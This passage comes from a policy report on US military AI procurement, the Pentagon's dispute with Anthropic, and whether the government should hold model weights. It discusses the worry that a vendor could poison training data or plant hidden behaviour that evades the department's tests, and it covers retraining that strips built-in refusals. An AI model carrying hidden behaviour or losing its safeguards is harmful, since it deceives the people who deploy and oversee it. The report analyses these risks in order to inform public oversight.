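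The final clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses one internally. It overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. Obligations now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which largely answers Nvidia's complaint. Contractors do not have to pass down the foreign-control requirements for a "fully open" model, one whose developer has published its code, training data and weights. Models with only their weights published are not exempt. Will reports that the ownership and licence terms are unchanged from June.

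The most useful addition for the military may be a definition of "government usage context", a phrase the March draft used without defining. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records qualify even if no single one reveals anything. If an intelligence unit suddenly sent ten times as many questions as usual, the vendor might see only the rising count and none of the content, but the count could suggest that an operation is coming.

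Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar who had proposed a similar test, said the definition helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and letting vendors maintain their products (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also saw a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thought parts of the clause could discourage companies from selling to the government.

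### What the Pentagon's own AI agreements provide

Neither set of rules governed the agreements that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The agreements were signed before the OMB memo's start date and are not GSA contracts. Because they are other transaction agreements, the DFARS defaults do not apply either, so the government's rights depend on the text of each agreement. In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

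The released terms give the most detail on the exchange of data and expertise. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four agreements have an information-sharing provision. The companies may receive benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what future models may be able to do, and comment on its AI strategy. One stated aim is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

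This could help the Pentagon get models that suit its needs, but it raises two problems that the OMB memo tries to prevent. If a company uses military data to refine a general model, its commercial customers may benefit from that data unless the agreement forbids such use. A benchmark also loses much of its value as an independent test once the vendor has seen it. Under the memo, vendors should not have access to the data that agencies use for independent evaluation. The Pentagon may keep separate tests to itself, but this isn't clear from the provision as reported.

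Later amendments added work, and OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 also provides for placing its engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff set up and use its system. These engineers can fix problems quickly and teach soldiers, but they may also become the only people who understand how the model fits into a command's work. If the Pentagon then changed vendors, that knowledge would leave with them. Knowledge-transfer terms are meant to prevent this loss.

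The status of another OpenAI document, version P00003, is in dispute. It contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" for military requests. That would go beyond GSA's March draft, which forbade some refusals but did not require a vendor to alter its weights. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the text was an early Pentagon proposal, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain the phrase. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft.

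Some evidence suggests that the disputed text was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released pages is labeled a draft. A separate document signed on 6 February also indicates that OpenAI accepted a version numbered P00003 that day. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed text was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Since two versions could have had the same number, the signed document does not establish which one OpenAI accepted. The phrase is therefore better evidence that the Pentagon wanted this term than that OpenAI agreed to it.

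The Intercept quotes no terms on intellectual property or weights. Its account does not show who owns a model that a company fine-tunes under these agreements, whether the Pentagon may keep a copy, or what happens to the model and any copy when an agreement ends. The agreements may well cover these points, because the government heavily redacted many of the pages. It withheld an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment, and had yet to release the other companies' agreements for classified networks, which Anthropic had declined to sign. It also blacked out the descriptions of items that amendments added to the companies' lists of deliverables, where a duty to hand over a model would normally appear.

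## Whether the government must hold the weights or only use them

A vendor can withdraw or change a model at any time while running it on its own servers. Once it delivers a copy of the weights to the government, it loses that power over the copy, though its licence may still forbid some uses. The table lists seven arrangements in order of increasing government control. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

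| Arrangement | Who can cut off or change the model | Who can test and retrain it | Who keeps it up to date | Who guards the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use over the vendor's servers | The vendor | The department can test its answers; only the vendor can retrain it | The vendor | The vendor |
| Vendor model in a classified government cloud | The department and the cloud host | Both can test it; retraining needs the vendor's agreement | The vendor supplies new versions and the department approves them | The cloud host, and the vendor for its own copy |
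| Weights in escrow | The vendor, until an agreed event releases the weights | The vendor, unless the contract lets others test the deposit | The vendor, if it must deposit each new version | The escrow agent and the vendor |
| Delivered copy for use only | The department | The department can test it but may not retrain it | The vendor, if the contract covers new versions | The department and the vendor |
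| Delivered copy with the right to retrain | The department | The department | The department, or the vendor for a fee | The department and the vendor |
| Open-weight model | The department, for its own copy | The department, within the public licence | The department, unless the developer publishes a new version | Nobody guards the original; the department guards its retrained version |
| Model the government trains itself | The department | The department | The department | The department |

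What each side can do in practice may differ from what it has a legal right to do. A vendor that cannot reach a delivered copy may still have the right to end the licence, which would leave the department with a working model it could not lawfully run. Engineers who have the weights and enough computing power can retrain them, so only the licence determines whether a copy is for use alone or also for retraining.

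Escrow's value as a compromise depends on the event that releases the weights. Bankruptcy is easy to define, but a vendor's refusal to support a lawful mission is much harder, because the two sides may disagree about whether it has happened. The department would also need computers and staff ready to run the model as soon as the weights arrived, so escrow may cost more than it appears to.

### The dispute with Anthropic

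In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that included the 30-day target for deploying new models. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the memo also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, and directed them to prefer models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications.

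Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used on classified networks, accepted most of this but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the exceptions. If it did not, he said, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. That act lets the government direct private production for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

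Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day but said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The department formalized the label in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

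Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, set out the department's fears in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior during operations, or poison its training data to introduce unwanted functions. Claude might also "drift", meaning get worse as the company introduced new data.

Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing this to a model already in use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats the company's account as undisputed. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the military's prompts. A monitoring tool in the military version records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the tool cannot block anything.

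A deployed Claude model also stays the same until someone replaces it. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model, which the cloud companies and the department test before approving it for operations. The same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could update its products without the department's consent, but said the question was being examined in an audit. By August the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

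An untrustworthy vendor could train a hidden behavior into a new version before delivering it, and the department's tests might miss it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two appeals judges took this worry seriously at a hearing in the second case, and that one of them called the model "a fundamental black box". Holding the weights would not remove this risk, because every copy of a compromised model has the same flaw. Engineers with a copy could study the model more closely, but they still can't read weights the way they read source code.

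The case looks different when the model runs on the vendor's own servers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and there is no evidence in the record that anyone acted maliciously. The agency still needed the vendor's help to do its work.

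Anthropic controlled the military version through its contract terms. It had no technical way to enforce its two exceptions and could not directly see whether the military was respecting them. Michael objected that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. Anthropic says it offered contract wording that disclaimed any role in operational decisions. If Michael's account is right, permission might have come too late in an emergency, but the model would still have been running.

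### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic. Lin (2026) wrote in the injunction that the department did not have to use Claude and could lawfully move to other vendors. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. The law at issue in that court concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description.

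The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority read the words "manipulate" and "deny" as requiring no hostile motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its conduct were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that on the majority's reading a contractor poses a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

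If the appeals ruling stands, it weakens the main control that a vendor keeps after handing over a model. Companies can still write limits into a licence, but the department may treat a company's willingness to enforce them as grounds to exclude it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, citing three major reversals since 2018, which is a fairly thin basis for a forecast.

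### How long replacement took

On 5 March the department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September. On 10 September Michael said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's Maven platform had moved months earlier. Because of the March injunction, the deadline is only a rough benchmark, and Michael did not explain what the 90% measured. Still, the move took at least six months, even under strong political pressure.

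Loading a different model was the quickest part of replacing Claude. A source close to Palantir calls it simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But staff also had to disconnect Claude from each program that used it, and every replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system can take months. She also worried that people who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would overlook a new model's different ones.

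The department does not appear to have published what the change cost. Some of the expense fell on its contractors, whose trade associations told the court that members had to re-engineer products to keep their defense contracts. Michael, the official who ran the change, says the results have been good, and that Maven users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster. The department has not released test results to support his account.

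Others are less sure that the military has found an adequate replacement. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites reports from March that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Michael's figure is from September, so the reports don't contradict it.

### The case for holding the weights

The most obvious reason for the government to want a copy of the weights is to keep the model running during a war. If a vendor goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or changes its policy, the military may lose access to a model on the vendor's servers, but it can keep running a copy on its own network. In this dispute, though, Claude was already on military networks, and Anthropic could not remove it and offered to help with an orderly handover. The department ended the arrangement, so owning a copy would not have prevented the disruption.

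A contract can also give the government some continuity without the weights. Trope points out that ordinary defense contracts, unlike most commercial ones, require the contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. When thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Maven, Google finished the contract and declined to seek the next one, which gave the Pentagon time to find another supplier. Other transaction agreements require a contractor to keep working during a dispute only if the parties negotiate that term, and no clause can keep a bankrupt company's servers running.

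The government may also be able to keep a model by using powers outside the contract. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Vendors may therefore have less power to withdraw than their contracts suggest. But relying on emergency powers would invite a lawsuit during a war, and a court might not accept that those powers cover a model's weights or let the government demand a version without its safeguards.

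Independent testing is a stronger reason to hold the weights when the government would otherwise use the model on the vendor's servers. There, the vendor can change the model after the test, so the results may describe a version that soldiers no longer use. Hosting in a classified cloud largely solves this, since the copy stays fixed and Anthropic neither performed nor supervised the department's evaluations. But testers may also need data. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check and monitor proprietary systems. Delivery of the weights would not include that data unless the contract also required it.

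The remaining arguments for holding the weights concern retraining and public control. To retrain a model, the department needs both a copy of the weights and permission to modify them. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has limited ability to oversee tools that inform life-and-death decisions because it mostly rents its AI. Holding the weights would help with oversight only if the department also had people able to examine and change the model.

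Holding a copy of a model's weights does not by itself free the government from limits on their use. Anthropic's two exceptions would still have applied if Claude's weights had been on the Pentagon's own computers under the same licence. The department could have ignored the exceptions, and Anthropic might never have known, but the department would have been breaking its agreement.

### The case for access

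A copy of a model goes out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software. The government was still fighting the company in court, yet officials discussed working with it on Mythos. According to news reports cited in the August ruling, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. Even a permanent licence to the older Claude models already on the military's networks would not have given it a substitute for Mythos.

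Running a large model also takes specialized chips and skilled staff. According to Toh and Ayoub, the department buys much of its computing from Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon under a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion. Even if the department held the weights, it could therefore still depend on a technology company to run them.

Theft is a more serious objection, because someone who steals the weights gets a working model and can study it for weaknesses. Each extra copy gives a thief another target, and an enemy could capture a copy on a drone or at a forward base. But Claude was already in classified clouds run by contractors, so moving it to a well-guarded government cloud might add little risk, while spreading copies across many bases would add much more.

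Vendors might also refuse to sell if they had to hand over the weights with a right to retrain them. After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon made deals with eight leading AI developers, who agreed to "all lawful use cases", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. Few companies seem willing to give up military work over limits on use. But broader use is much easier for a company to accept, so these deals don't show that vendors would agree to hand over their weights on those terms.

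Even a broad right to use a model does little for the government during an operation if the vendor's safeguards block the request. OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified network just as Anthropic lost its place there. It accepted "any lawful use", but said in March that it deploys only through the cloud and keeps control of access, monitoring and enforcement. In principle, that gives OpenAI more technical control over its military models than Anthropic had over its own. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful request. Outsiders can't tell whether the contract settles this, because the Pentagon has withheld the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment.

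### Who should set the limits

Developers also worry about retraining because it can weaken a model's built-in limits, deliberately or by accident. A model learns during training to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are part of its weights. The limits in the licence would still apply after retraining, but a company that can't see how the military uses its model can't check whether they are followed. Removing a refusal also doesn't make the model better at the task, so if Anthropic is right that Claude can't reliably choose targets on its own, a version that no longer refuses to do so would be more dangerous.

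Michael replies that the department wants safeguards, provided they suit lawful military work. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Michael argues that Congress, the president and federal agencies should make the rules, and that it is "not democratic" for one company to add its own. Michael's example is a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to manage the defense unaided. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly objects to the uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

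Michael makes a good case about who should decide, but a less convincing one that current law is enough, because the government usually interprets that law itself, often in secret. Tillipman notes that a contractor who disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling, by which time the operation is over. Tillipman calls on Congress and the courts, rather than vendors, to settle these questions in public. The need for such rules would grow with government control of the weights, because a model that the government trained itself would have no vendor's limits.

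### Several vendors or public capacity

Michael wants to reduce dependence by buying from several companies, and told reporters that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel, because the leading model changes so often. According to Defense One, an executive at Oracle, which sells the cloud services that would host these models, told Nextgov/FCW that the department wants to replace Anthropic with four providers. Having several vendors protects the military if one leaves or falls behind, but only if the others already have security approval and working connections to military software. It wouldn't help if all the vendors insisted on the same restriction.

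An open-weight model could serve as a fallback, but the department would have to run and maintain it, and adversaries could study the same weights. A model that the government trained itself could stay secret and would need no outside licence. However, the government would have to compete with AI companies for researchers and chips, and train a successor whenever the model fell behind.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, starting with the data systems that models learn from and analyze. They do not propose that it build all its own models, and they would have it keep buying commercial technology where that saves money. They accept that the public would have to bear some inefficiency and high initial costs. The replacement of Claude gives some support for starting with data, because the military changed the model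 inside Maven within months but kept Palantir's platform, where much of its targeting data resides.
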